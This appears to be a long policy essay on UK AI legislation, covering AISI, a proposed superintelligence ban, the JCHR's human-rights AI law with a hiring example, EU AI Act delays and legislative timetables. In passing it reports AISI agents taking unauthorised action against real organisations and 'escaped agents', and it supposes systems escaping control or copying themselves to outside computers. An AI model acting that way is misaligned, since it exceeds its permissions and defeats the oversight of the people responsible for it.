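The main reason to keep AISI separate from the regulator is that AISI learns a great deal from developers who want its help. Engineers may be less willing to discuss a problem they only half understand with someone who can halt their project. AISI also runs risky experiments. Its agents took unauthorised action against real organisations in July, and if AISI were the regulator, it would have had to investigate itself. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan described AISI's role in April as building evidence to inform government decisions, which fits the committee's division of labour.

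The drawback is that few people can do this work. A new regulator would compete for them with AISI and with companies that pay far more, and if it couldn't hire enough of them, it would end up repeating AISI's conclusions. It could have a small staff of lawyers, investigators and enough technical people to question AISI's advice, and a legal right to commission tests from AISI. Australia seems to be planning a similar arrangement. On 10 November its government proposed a new AI safety regulator to enforce duties on frontier companies, although the country already has an AI Safety Institute.

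### Banning superintelligence

TechRadar reports that more than 70 MPs and peers have backed calls to ban development of the most dangerous AI systems, with powers to monitor and control them. Alex Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill is the latest of several private members' bills intended to curb or control AI, according to Mondaq. The proposal that LabourList published would make it illegal to pursue superintelligence and would set up monitoring to enforce the ban.

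The argument for a ban starts from the fact that nobody knows how to control an AI system much more capable than its makers. OpenAI itself has written that nobody should deploy a superintelligent system unless they can reliably align it. Supporters of a ban would restrict development as well, because a system that can outwit its makers might escape before anyone decides to deploy it. If it did, a government could not rely on fines or a withdrawal order afterwards.

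Defining superintelligence is the first difficulty. LabourList describes it as "smarter-than-human AI", and Koopman's article as systems that outperform people at virtually all tasks. Current models already beat most people at some tasks and fail at others that a child can do, so a court would have to decide which tasks count and how many are enough. Sobel's definition, which is based on a system's ability to defeat the authorities, avoids that question but is no easier to test.

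Drafters could avoid some of this by banning particular acts. A law might forbid companies from letting AI systems design and train their successors without human approval, or from building agents that copy themselves to outside computers. Inspectors could check a company's records for these acts without having to judge how intelligent its systems were. But a company could comply and still reach superintelligence by slower, supervised steps, so supporters of a complete ban would want a stricter law.

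Ministers have objected mainly on grounds of competition. In a Lords debate in January 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), the government's spokesperson said that Britain's resilience and strategic advantage depended on being competitive, and that "it matters who influences and builds the models". This is a strong objection to a ban in Britain alone, which would leave development to American and Chinese companies. It is weaker against the international ban that the open letter endorsed on LabourList asks for, because every country would give up the same thing. An international ban would depend on governments being able to check on each other. Large data centres are hard to hide, but a secret project would need fewer chips as training becomes more efficient.

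A ban could also deprive the public of some of AI's benefits. LabourList argues that companies would redirect their efforts towards useful tools, for example in medicine. Some would, but nobody knows whether the most valuable medical advances can come from specialised systems or will need the general ability that the ban is meant to prevent. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, tried to allow for this in a public statement in October 2025. It asked for a prohibition that would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it.

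Written that way, the ban would work much like the committee's safety evidence and power to stop, with the developer having to meet the burden of proof before it got permission. Even an unconditional ban would need a regulator that could inspect training and halt it, since prosecution afterwards would come too late. A government that wanted to keep the option of a ban would therefore have to create most of the committee's powers first.

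## A single law for all AI

The duties designed by the BIST Committee apply to dangerous systems and fall mainly on the companies that develop them. The Joint Committee on Human Rights (JCHR) wants a law that would also cover employers that use AI to screen job applicants, prisons that use it to profile inmates and companies that use it to scan faces in public places. Its report of 14 September 2026, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, makes the fullest British case for a single law on AI.

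The committee began its inquiry in July 2025, received over 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 59 numbered findings in the committee's report, including 20 recommendations to the government.

### What the committee proposes

The committee starts from the principle that whoever can best prevent a harm should be responsible for preventing it. At present developers can pass much of the liability to their customers. The Human Rights Act 1998 does little to stop them because, as Mondaq explains, it applies only to public authorities, and private companies do nearly all AI development.

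The committee would therefore give duties to everyone in the supply chain. A company that designs, develops or uses a system would have to look for serious risks to human rights and deal with them. How much it had to do would depend on its role and how serious the risk was. Developers would also have to give their customers enough information to make their own checks. The committee suggests the EU AI Act as a starting point for these duties.

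Low-risk systems, such as those that help people shop or plan a social event, would face few requirements. High-risk systems would need approval before anyone could sell or use them, because regulators currently cannot block a dangerous system before its release. The committee wants Parliament to put broad principles in the Act and leave the details to codes of practice, which are quicker to update. That should help the rules keep up with the technology, but companies cannot yet tell from the report which risk level would apply to their products.

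Some uses would be illegal, however careful the user was, because the committee considers them incompatible with human rights. Its examples are subliminal techniques, software that infers people's emotions, and "inappropriate use of profiling or biometric data", such as face scans. A public consultation would settle the details. Depending on how "inappropriate" is defined, the law could ban all police facial recognition or hardly any. The law would also ban superintelligence, which campaigners want to ban through a separate Act.

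The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants organisations to disclose when they use AI in ways that significantly affect people, and to explain what they use it for. People often do not know that an AI system played a part in a decision about them, so they have no reason to challenge it. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, describes knowing when AI is used and having a way to get redress as fundamental to the plan.

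The committee would not accept a "human in the loop" who lacked the information or independence to examine the result properly, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026). Ministers could tighten the requirement for human review without a new Act, since they can already make regulations on automated decisions under the UK's General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR).

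A single statutory regulator would enforce the law. It would test systems, approve or refuse high-risk ones, withdraw unsafe ones from the market and punish companies that broke its codes. It would also take complaints from the public, keep a public record of incidents and order remedies in individual cases. The committee proposes this because nobody coordinates the existing regulators, and people who think AI has harmed them do not know where to complain. The new regulator would be much bigger than the one the BIST Committee wants for high-risk development.

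The JCHR's plan also contains most of what a frontier law would need. Mondaq reports that it would put AISI on a statutory footing and require developers of powerful models to submit new ones for testing. Ministers who prefer a narrow law could adopt only that part, but they would leave out provisions that affect people such as job applicants.

### A job application

Suppose a retailer receives 1,000 applications for shop-floor jobs, 600 from men and 400 from women. It uses a screening tool that a small British supplier trained on the records of people who had done well in similar jobs. The tool has learned to mark down candidates with gaps in their employment, including people who took time off to raise children, most of whom are women. It recommends 150 of the men (25 per cent) and 60 of the women (15 per cent) for interview. At the men's rate, it would have recommended 100 women.

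A frontier-only law would not apply to this tool. Training it might take 10¹⁵ operations, a ten-billionth of the European threshold for the most powerful models. Even if the supplier had built it on a frontier model, AISI's tests for cyber-attacks or biological weapons would not reveal how the tool treats women with career breaks.

One of the rejected women spent four years looking after her children. Lord Chris Holmes' *AI Regulation Report* (2025) describes a graduate in much the same position, who suspects that shortlisting software is discriminating against them but does not know how to appeal.

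| What she needs | What she can do now | What the committee would add |
|---|---|---|
| **To know that software screened her** | Rely on the retailer to tell her, which it must do if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision | A right to be told, and given an explanation, whenever a system significantly affects her |
| **Someone to reconsider** | Ask for a person to review a fully automated decision | A reviewer with enough information and independence to disagree with the tool |
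| **Evidence of unfairness** | Ask for her own data, and look for facts that suggest discrimination | A regulator that can test the tool, probably before the supplier sells it |
| **Action against the supplier** | Very little, unless she can show that it knowingly helped the retailer to discriminate | Duties on the supplier to look for such risks and warn the retailer about them |
| **A remedy** | Take the retailer to an employment tribunal, normally within a few months | An order from the regulator, without prohibitive costs, and withdrawal of the tool |

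Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) write in *AI & Human Rights* that organisations do not currently have to tell people when they use AI in a decision. That is true of tools that assist a person, but UK GDPR requires organisations to tell people about significant decisions that software makes alone. The retailer can avoid this duty by having a recruiter review the tool's list. A recruiter who reviews all 1,000 candidates in four hours spends about 14 seconds on each, but the retailer may still argue that a human made the decision. The committee's stricter rule is meant for cases like this.

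At a tribunal, the woman needs facts that point to discrimination before the retailer has to justify itself. If she had the interview figures, she would have a good case, and the retailer would have to show that its preference for unbroken employment was a proportionate way to find good staff. But she knows only that the retailer rejected her, and telling her about the tool would not give her the figures. Even the figures would not prove that she was one of the 40 women who lost out. The regulator's power to test the tool would therefore probably help more than disclosure.

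Workplace monitoring creates similar problems after hiring. The retailer might use software that flags slow workers for discipline, including a man who needs more breaks because of a disability. He can already complain that his employer has failed to make reasonable adjustments. Under the committee's law, he would also learn that the software had flagged him, and the supplier would have to check for this risk. If the software claimed to detect boredom from his face, it would probably be illegal. The EU already bans the use of AI to infer emotions at work, except for safety reasons, according to Mondaq's *AI In The Workplace*.

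### Frontier dangers and everyday harms

Supporters of a narrow law argue that the most severe risks come from a few developers. A model that helped someone make a pathogen could do more damage than every unfair hiring tool in the country combined, and only a handful of companies could build it. Lord Watson, a Labour peer, told the Lords in June 2026 that Claude Mythos had exposed serious risks that begin during development. According to Parallel Parliament, he called the government's preference for regulating AI at the point of use a "weaker approach" than the one Labour had promised.

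The JCHR replies that ordinary systems are already hurting people. Besides the unfair treatment of workers and prisoners, its report describes sexualised deepfakes of women and girls. Two further examples come from benefit systems, and both involved software far less advanced than frontier AI. In 2024 the Department for Work and Pensions released an internal assessment, which had found that its software for detecting benefit fraud picked out people of some ages and nationalities more than others. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring system that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

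The committee's summary does not estimate how many people AI has harmed in Britain, so it is better evidence that these harms exist than of how common they are. But one faulty product can repeat a mistake many times. If 200 employers each used the retailer's tool on as many applicants as the retailer did, 8,000 women would miss an interview. The severity of frontier risks is a good reason to regulate frontier developers first, or most strictly, but not to exempt everyone else.

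### Is a small law easier to pass?

A law for a handful of companies needs a threshold, a short list of duties and a fairly small regulator, while the JCHR's law would need levels of risk, a consultation on bans, an approval process, and codes of practice for settings as different as schools and prisons. Lord Harper, a Conservative, told the Lords he would support a short law requiring existing regulators to adopt common principles. He did not want Parliament to repeat the Online Safety Act and still be discussing the legislation in seven years.

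Supporters of a broad law can answer that a small law is easier to draft partly because it leaves out the difficult question of how developers and users should share responsibility. If the rejected applicant complains, the retailer can say it relied on the supplier's product, and the supplier can say the retailer chose how to use it. Their contract may also protect the supplier from paying for any harm. The committee's duties would make it harder for each to blame the other, but Parliament would have to be careful not to excuse the retailer. Ludlam and colleagues argue that businesses must remain responsible for how they use AI, and that sharing accountability would protect people best.

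Recent history also gives reason to doubt that a narrow bill would get through Parliament easily. In January 2025 the government promised to consult "shortly" on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). That October, a witness told the JCHR that the consultation was rumoured to be delayed until the new year. The witness expected the bill to be so narrow that it would do little about recent systems such as ChatGPT, because the government had said it was about "tomorrow’s models, not today’s" (UK Parliament transcript). Ministers never introduced the bill, despite its narrow scope.

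Breadth alone has not put ministers off planning a cross-economy law. The King's Speech of May 2026 announced a regulating for growth bill, which would let businesses in any sector try out new products, including AI, under relaxed rules. Lord Clement-Jones warned that successful trials could lead ministers to remove the relevant laws permanently. However, a bill that loosens rules will meet less resistance from business than one that adds them.

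### What sector regulators can and cannot do

Baroness Lloyd, then a junior minister, told peers that the government favoured regulating most AI at the point of use because AI has many applications and existing regulators understand the risks and competition in their own fields. Lord Markham, a Conservative, thought one regulator could not cover business, health, education, defence and the media. Baroness Antrobus, a Labour peer, argued that military AI needs its own approach. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, which accompanied the committee's last report before the 2024 election, also said that regulating AI by sector was right.

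That committee nonetheless wanted the next government to find out where regulators lacked the powers or remit to deal with AI, as Wiggin notes. Lord Holmes raised the same problem when he asked Baroness Lloyd what happens in a field with no competent regulator. Recruitment is close to being such a field, because the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office each deal with part of it but neither can approve or refuse a new AI product, according to Computer Weekly.

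Existing regulators can still do more than this suggests. In 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office published the results of its audits of companies that make AI recruitment tools. It found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with protected characteristics, and that some guessed a person's gender or ethnicity from details such as their name. It made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them at least in part. So a regulator with no special AI powers was able to improve tools before they rejected more people. But the companies had agreed to the audits, and the worst suppliers are the least likely to agree to one.

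Baroness Chakrabarti compared AI with medicines, which also do great good and great damage, and pointed out that no developed country would do without a medicines regulator. Her comparison is a better argument for requiring approval than for having a single regulator. A medicines regulator checks one kind of product, using methods scientists have developed over decades, while a regulator for all AI would have to judge hiring tools, weather forecasts and military drones. Ludlam and colleagues warn that a central body could lack specialist knowledge and apply the same approach everywhere, so they expect it to need close links with existing regulators.

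The public seems to want a regulator. Lord Clement-Jones cited research by the Ada Lovelace Institute in which 89 per cent of people supported an independent regulator with enforcement powers. That figure does not settle whether the regulator should cover everyone or only frontier developers.

### Europe's postponed duties

The EU has already passed a broad AI law, the EU AI Act, but has had trouble putting part of it into effect. The European Commission gives the example of a CV-screening tool, where both the developer and a bank that uses the tool have duties under the Act. The duties for high-risk systems like this one were due to start in August 2026, but a few days before, an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027. For companies that build high-risk AI into products such as medical devices, the deadline was postponed by a year, to 2 August 2028.

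The main reason the European Commission gave was that the technical standards were not ready. These standards translate a general duty, such as using suitable training data, into steps a company can follow and an inspector can check. Some member states were also late in choosing the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission also proposed to reduce the burden, with simpler paperwork for more medium-sized firms and fewer demands for monitoring products after sale.

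This is good evidence that a broad law takes a long time to prepare, and that passing it is only part of the work. The JCHR's plan would probably face the same problem, because a British regulator would have to write codes before companies knew how to comply. The regulator might finish sooner than the EU, which has to coordinate 27 countries, but it would also need to recruit staff and learn about dozens of industries.

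No company has yet had to comply with the high-risk duties, so the delay is not evidence of what they cost. A broad law also need not be slow in every part. The EU's bans on certain uses, including emotion inference at work, took effect on time in February 2025, as did its duties on developers of general-purpose models that August. Supporters of a narrow law can fairly point out that the developer duties are the closest to a frontier law, but the bans, which apply to everyone, also started on schedule. A ban on reading workers' emotions needs far less technical preparation than a rule on how to measure bias.

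Postponement also has a drawback, because someone rejected by an unfair tool in Paris in January 2027 will not have the protection that European legislators had promised.

Small firms have good reason to worry about the paperwork, whenever a law is passed. Patrick Gibbs of Epiphany Dynamics, quoted by Ludlam and colleagues, warned that small firms could face "compliance costs designed for a completely different category of company". He wanted a bill to distinguish between small and large operators. The JCHR's risk levels only partly do this, because a five-person start-up that makes hiring software would still be classed as high-risk.

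A broad law is also hard to enforce. New York City has required yearly bias audits of some automated hiring tools since 2023. When researchers from Cornell University and two other organisations checked 391 employers, they found published audit results from 18. The others did not necessarily break the law, since some may not have used the tools or may have decided that the rule did not apply to them, but the city could hardly tell which ones had broken it. A regulator can watch five frontier developers far more closely than thousands of employers.

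### Lord Holmes's bill

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill to regulate all AI in November 2023, before the JCHR began its inquiry. His Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill would have created an AI Authority to coordinate the existing regulators, look for gaps between them and accredit independent auditors. Every business that developed or used AI would have needed an AI officer to make sure it used the technology safely and fairly. Suppliers would have had to label products that used AI, and companies training a model would have had to keep a record of other people's data and creative work that they used.

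His authority would have been less powerful than the JCHR's regulator, because existing bodies would have kept most of the enforcement. But the bill was more demanding in other ways. Its duty to have an AI officer applied in principle to a two-person company that used a chatbot, though ministers could have made exceptions. The JCHR's levels of risk improve on this.

The Lords passed the bill on 10 May 2024. The minister, Viscount Camrose, described the government's progress with its own approach, according to Parallel Parliament (2024). Rishi Sunak called a general election 12 days later, and the bill fell. Lord Holmes reintroduced the same text in March 2025, as Whittaker notes in *AI Regulations for the UK*. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists no debate after the second bill's first reading, and it fell at the end of the session.

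In 2025 Lord Holmes also proposed amending the Employment Rights Bill to cover AI at work. Ministers had told him they preferred to deal with AI one field at a time, and employment was an obvious field, but the bill became law without his amendments. This weakens the government's case for its approach. If ministers reject a general law because each field should have its own rules, they need to be willing to make those rules when a suitable bill comes along.

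### A frontier law first, then a broader one

Parliament could pass a frontier law now and leave AI in hiring, policing and benefits to a second Act. The first Act could start with the JCHR's proposal for compulsory testing by AISI and add some of the BIST Committee's duties. By the time the second Act was drafted, the EU's high-risk duties might have been in force for a year or two, so ministers could see what compliance cost and which standards worked. British companies that sell in the EU would also benefit if the two sets of rules matched. Executives from Meta and Microsoft told the JCHR they would welcome more harmonised international standards, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*.

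The second Act might never come. Escaped agents and cyber-attacks have convinced many MPs that AI legislation is urgent, and a frontier law would relieve much of that pressure. People who lose jobs or benefits because of unfair software are less visible, partly because many do not know what happened. Ministers could also say that they had dealt with AI and move on. The Conservatives' 2023 white paper postponed a legal duty on regulators, which was never introduced. The Leveson inquiry into the press was also meant to have two parts, but the government cancelled the second in 2018, more than five years after the first had reported.

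Parliament could make this less likely by setting a deadline in the frontier law for ministers to publish a draft of the broader one. A later government could repeal that requirement, but it would have to do so openly. An expiry date for the frontier law would put more pressure on ministers, who would have to return to Parliament to keep its rules in force. It would also be riskier, because a government that opposed regulation could let the rules lapse by doing nothing.

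Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer, suggested a commission like the one Mary Warnock led on human fertilisation and embryology, followed by government consultation papers. Warnock's committee began in 1982 and reported in 1984, and Parliament passed the resulting Act in 1990. Eight years would be too long to leave frontier development without a law, but a commission could work on the harder questions about everyday AI after Parliament had dealt with frontier models. Its members would also have reason to object if ministers neglected the second Act.

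The job applicant could get some help without waiting for either law. Ministers could use their existing powers under UK GDPR to define meaningful human involvement, as the JCHR recommends. The supplier would still have no new duties, but the retailer could no longer treat a recruiter's 14-second look as a human decision.

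## How soon Parliament could and should act

Even if ministers had decided in early December 2026 to write a frontier AI law, its main duties would probably not have applied to developers before the second half of 2028. Parliament can pass a bill in a day when it has to, but a law on AI development also needs a regulator, definitions and rules that companies can follow, and these take longer to set up than a bill takes to pass. Whether Parliament should act as fast as it can is a separate question, because Burnham wants other countries to agree on principles first.

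### A new bill in the next session

The current session opened in May 2026 with a programme of 37 bills, according to The Week's *What's in the King's Speech?* (2026). The next King's Speech will be in May 2027 if this session lasts a year, but the government has not announced a date. The last session ran for 22 months, and another of that length would end in March 2028. Burnham could also end the session early, since he inherited its programme from Keir Starmer. Ministers can introduce a bill that was not in the speech, but it would have to compete for time with those that were.

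The table assumes that ministers introduce a frontier bill on 1 June 2027, and applies the pace of three recent laws to it.

| Pace of | Introduction to royal assent | Royal assent to main duties or powers | A frontier bill would get royal assent in | Its main duties would start in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **National Security and Investment Act 2021** | 5½ months | 8 months | November 2027 | July 2028 |
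| **Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024** | 13 months | 7 months | June 2028 | February 2029 |
| **Online Safety Act 2023** | 19 months | 17 months | January 2029 | May 2030 |

The 2021 Act lets ministers block company takeovers that threaten national security. It was quick partly because a government department runs the system, so nobody had to set up a regulator. The 2024 Act is a closer match for a narrow AI law, because it gives the Competition and Markets Authority powers over a few very large technology companies. But that regulator already existed, whereas the BIST Committee wants a new one for AI, so February 2029 may be optimistic. If the regulator also had to designate developers one by one, and the first designation took nine months, as Google's did, no developer would have duties until about November 2029.

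The Online Safety Act took almost six years, under five prime ministers, to get from a white paper to its first duties, and nearly three of those years passed before the bill reached Parliament. Theresa May's government published the white paper in April 2019. Ministers published a draft bill in May 2021 and introduced the bill in Parliament in March 2022. They paused it that summer, during a Conservative leadership contest, and it became law in October 2023. Ofcom then had to consult on codes of practice, so the duties on illegal content started in March 2025 and those protecting children in July. A law on frontier AI should be quicker, since it would cover a handful of companies rather than the many thousands of services Ofcom regulates.

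The cyber bill is a less encouraging comparison, because it is a fairly technical measure and still was not law in early December 2026, almost 29 months after the government announced it. The government announced the bill in July 2024 but introduced it only in November 2025, according to Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025). UK Parliament records show that a Commons committee had finished examining it by early February 2026. The bill then waited more than four months for its remaining Commons stages, partly because the session ended and ministers had to reintroduce it.

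At that pace, a frontier bill announced in May 2027 would be unfinished in October 2029. This Parliament must dissolve by 9 July 2029, so the bill would fall at the general election. Ministers who want a law before then need to start work on a draft during the winter of 2026 to 2027 to have it ready when the session opens.

Some of the law could come into force sooner than the table suggests. New criminal offences in the Online Safety Act, such as sending threatening messages, took effect three months after royal assent because they did not depend on Ofcom's codes. A frontier law could likewise start with protection for whistleblowers and a duty to answer the regulator's questions. Once the 2021 takeovers Act was in force, ministers could examine deals completed since the day after the bill was introduced. If an AI regulator could similarly ask for safety records going back to June 2027,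 developers would have a reason to keep them from that date, months before the bill passed.

### Amending the cyber bill

In early December 2026 the cyber bill was the quickest way to get anything about AI into law, but it was nearly too late to add much. Once both Houses have gone through a bill, they pass it back and forth until they agree, and any new proposal has to be relevant to something still in dispute. Downing Street's promise of another amendment suggests that ministers expected at least one more chance to change the text. They might have been able to widen their clause on AI incidents a little, but a whole system for supervising frontier development would not have fitted.

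Even the AI clause will take time to have an effect, because ministers must first consult industry and make regulations. Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* expects reporting thresholds, deadlines and the definition of a critical supplier to be settled at that stage too. If the bill gets royal assent in February 2027, ministers might consult for three months from April, take another three to six months to respond and draft the regulations, and then need about two months for Parliament to approve them. The rules would then start between December 2027 and March 2028.

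So the quickest ordinary route would probably produce its first AI rules just after the Manchester summit, and those rules would cover incidents at essential services rather than the training of frontier models.

### Emergency legislation

On Saturday 12 April 2025, ministers recalled Parliament from its Easter break because the Chinese owner of British Steel seemed about to let the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe go out. The Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act became law that evening and let ministers tell the company what to do. A permanent solution took longer; according to The Week, the King's Speech 13 months later included a bill to let the government nationalise British Steel fully.

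Parliament could pass an emergency AI law quickly if the law gave ministers only a few powers. Ministers could then order a British data centre to stop running a model, forbid a release in the UK or demand a company's records, without waiting for codes of practice. They could not create a competent regulator in a day, and their powers would be weak against a model running abroad.

Laws made this fast can also go wrong. In July 2014 Parliament passed the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act, which made phone and internet companies keep records of their customers' communications. The bill went through in four days, so MPs had little chance to find faults in it. A year later the High Court ruled that part of the Act was incompatible with EU law.

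Ministers can reduce this danger by publishing a draft emergency bill before they need it. In 2011 the coalition government did this with two draft bills that would have let police hold terrorist suspects without charge for up to 28 days instead of 14. A joint committee of MPs and peers examined the drafts, and ministers kept them in reserve. A similar draft for AI would take little effort. But it would help only if ministers recognised an emergency in time, and AISI's directors have warned that the signs of self-improving AI may appear only after the self-improvement has begun.

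### How much models could change in the meantime

Michelle Donelan objected in 2023 that new models arrive faster than laws, and the dates in the table support her. If a new generation appears every six months, as she estimated, there would be about three between December 2026 and July 2028, and about seven by May 2030.

AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months, and later that it was doubling in under five. If the slower rate continued, models would manage tasks nearly three times as long by the summit in November 2027, and over nine times as long by February 2029. With a doubling every five months, they would manage tasks about five times as long by the summit and 37 times as long by February 2029. The two estimates for February 2029 differ by a factor of four, so it is very uncertain how capable the models covered by the law would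 be. These figures also cover only one kind of task, and a trend that has lasted a few years can slow down.

A threshold based on computing power would also become outdated while the bill went through Parliament. If Parliament set one in June 2027 and the duties began 20 months later, developers could by then reach the same performance with between a third and a sixteenth of the computing power, based on Epoch AI's range for efficiency gains.

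Both sides can use these numbers. A minister may conclude that any rule written now will be obsolete when it starts, but a rule written a year later would face the same delay between drafting and enforcement, and the technology would be changing no more slowly.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham proposes instead to seek agreement abroad before legislating at home. The United States hosts the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026. Britain then takes over the presidency and hosts the Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street has published the four guardrails that Burnham wants in the agreement, but negotiators would still have to settle difficult details of each.

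| Guardrail | What countries would still have to settle | What Britain could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans stay in control** | How much work a model may do unsupervised, especially in building its successor | Set rules for work done in Britain, with only indirect pressure elsewhere |
| **Developers are open about risks and incidents** | What counts as an incident, how soon to report it and who sees the report | Require reports from companies that sell in Britain |
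| **Independent experts check developers** | Who counts as independent, and whether one country accepts another's tests | Require a test before a sale in Britain |
| **AI is built for good and kept from bad actors** | Which models are too dangerous to publish or to sell to everyone | Restrict British services, but not copies published abroad |

Some of the details should come from the international standards that AISI is to publish before the Miami meeting. These could define an incident or describe how to run a test, so that a result from London means the same in Washington or Tokyo. If Parliament used AISI's definitions in a British law and other countries later adopted them, Britain would have less to rewrite.

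### The case for agreement first

The best reason to wait for a Compact is that it could apply to developers Britain cannot easily control. If the United States accepted and enforced the first guardrail, American officials could halt a dangerous test in California, which no British regulator could do. China could set conditions on open-weight models before anyone in Britain downloaded them.

Common rules would also be cheaper to follow. Business Quarter suggests that an international agreement could become the basis for national requirements, which would help developers that work in several countries. If Britain gave companies 24 hours to report an incident, and the G20 later chose 72 hours and defined incidents differently, Parliament would have to amend its law or leave companies with two sets of rules. Burnham told MPs that he wanted a conversation about guardrails "because then we are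 all talking the same language", according to Byrne. He also said Britain had no monopoly on wisdom. As host, he might find it harder to persuade other countries that he had an open mind if Parliament had already passed a detailed law.

But the G20 works by consensus and its declarations have no legal force. It includes the United States, whose president has rejected global control of AI. Britain and the United States both declined to sign the Paris AI summit declaration in February 2025, which was much less demanding than the Compact would be. Trump may accept a short text about human control, since few leaders would want to oppose it, but a text he could accept might not require anything new from American companies.

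Even a successful Compact would bind developers only after each country had put it into law. In October 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax for large multinational companies. The British rules took effect 26 months later, at the end of 2023. With the same delay after the summit, a law based on the Compact would start in January 2030. Countries can also reopen an agreement, as they did in January 2026 when they exempted American multinationals from the tax's main charges after pressure from Washington.

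For other international problems, national laws came before the treaty. In 1978 the United States banned most aerosols containing chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, and in 1987 a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, limited those chemicals worldwide. American manufacturers who expected more rules at home had a reason to want the same rules for their foreign competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have both asked for some compulsory rules, might push for a Compact for a similar reason if a British or American law were on its way.

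Britain has also tried a temporary national measure. In April 2020 it introduced a 2 per cent tax on the British revenue of large digital companies, and promised to remove it once countries agreed on a global solution. They have not, so the tax remains. It has raised money in the meantime, but has also caused years of argument with the United States. A temporary AI law might well bring benefits before any global agreement, but also cause a similar dispute.

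### Why the committee does not want to wait

The BIST Committee supports an international agreement and wants its own bill in the next session. According to SCL, the committee says that pursuing an agreement must not delay safeguards at home. It gave ministers three months, until about 18 February 2027, to publish their objectives for the G20 presidency. It wants them to name their negotiating priorities, the ministers responsible and the milestones. The committee also wants the talks to cover access to models, safety assessments, incident reporting and high-risk releases, and ministers to look at the options for a treaty.

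Objectives like these would let Parliament judge whether waiting was producing anything. If one milestone were, for example, a draft definition of an incident by the summer, MPs would know by then whether the talks were on course. Without milestones, ministers could keep describing the negotiations as promising until the summit.

Burnham has accepted that some safeguards may be needed before the summit, which weakens the argument for negotiating first and legislating afterwards. If he meant new legal duties on developers, ministers would have to introduce a bill before the talks ended, and even on the fastest timetable in the table, its main duties would not be in force by then. Ministers plan to spend 2027 negotiating. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, told the BBC that he expected a "large, large number of hacking incidents" that year, IBTimes UK reported, though this is only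 one person's forecast.

The two timetables conflict less than they seem to. A bill introduced in June 2027 and moving at the pace of the 2024 competition law would still be seven months from becoming law at the time of the summit. Ministers could amend it to match whatever the G20 agreed. If the talks failed, the bill would already be about halfway through Parliament.

If ministers began only after the summit, they might introduce a bill in January 2028. At the same pace it would become law in February 2029, and its duties would start that September, after the latest possible date for a general election. Waiting for a King's Speech in May 2028 would be riskier, because the bill would not pass until the end of June 2029, days before Parliament has to dissolve. Prime ministers usually call an election earlier than they must. Putting agreement first could therefore leave the decision to the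 next government, even if Burnham intends to legislate.

Starting in June 2027 could harm relations with the United States, since American officials might see the bill as an attempt to force them to act. Ministers could reduce this risk by publishing the bill as a draft for consultation in the spring. But they would have to start the consultation soon, or it would only add another delay.

### Too early or too late

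Donelan told MPs that "rushing to legislate will not help anybody", according to UK Parliament, whereas Alex Sobel of the JCHR wants protections in place before the feared risks become real. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem behind this disagreement in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology and changing it is expensive.

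The EU AI Act was drafted too early. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their uses and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, legislators had to add a set of duties for the models behind it, and some of their choices, such as the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, soon became hard to maintain. But they already had a draft to amend, so they could respond faster than if they had started from nothing.

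British rules for social media came too late for some of the people they were meant to protect. Molly Russell was 14 when she died in November 2017, and a coroner later found that material she had seen online about self-harm and suicide had contributed to her death. Social media companies' duties to protect children from such material began in July 2025. By then they had spent nearly two decades building services that recommend content automatically, and they had to alter products that hundreds of millions of people used.

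Frontier AI has features of both cases. Parliament does not know what models will do in 2029, but companies are already using AI to build their next models, and each month of this makes the practice harder to restrict. A contributor to Computer Weekly paraphrased a warning from Gaia Marcus, who directs the Ada Lovelace Institute, as "wait-and-see inevitably becomes whack-a-mole".

How early Parliament should act also depends on what duty it imposes. If a law requires companies to report incidents but defines "incident" badly, they waste some time on paperwork and ministers correct the definition. Officials still learn from the reports what is happening inside the companies, which is the knowledge Parliament lacks. A detailed limit on what models may do is harder to get right in advance, and a mistake could block a useful product or give false confidence in a dangerous one. Parliament's lack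 of knowledge is therefore a good reason to delay detailed limits but a poor one to delay reporting.

### Leaving the details to ministers

Parliament could pass a broad AI Act soon. The Act would name the duties and leave the thresholds, forms and test methods to regulations, which ministers can change in months as they learn more. The cyber bill follows this pattern.

Peers argued about such powers when they debated chatbots in the Crime and Policing Bill. De Wolfe reports in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots* that they voted by 203 to 148 for an amendment from Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, making it an offence to supply a chatbot that gives advice on terrorism or one whose maker has not assessed that risk. They also backed a government amendment, which became the power to change the Online Safety Act by regulation. Lord Hanson, the minister, said the government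 had drafted it broadly because "there is no stable technological line" between categories of chatbot. Lady Kidron replied that it "creates powers, but offers no promise of protection".

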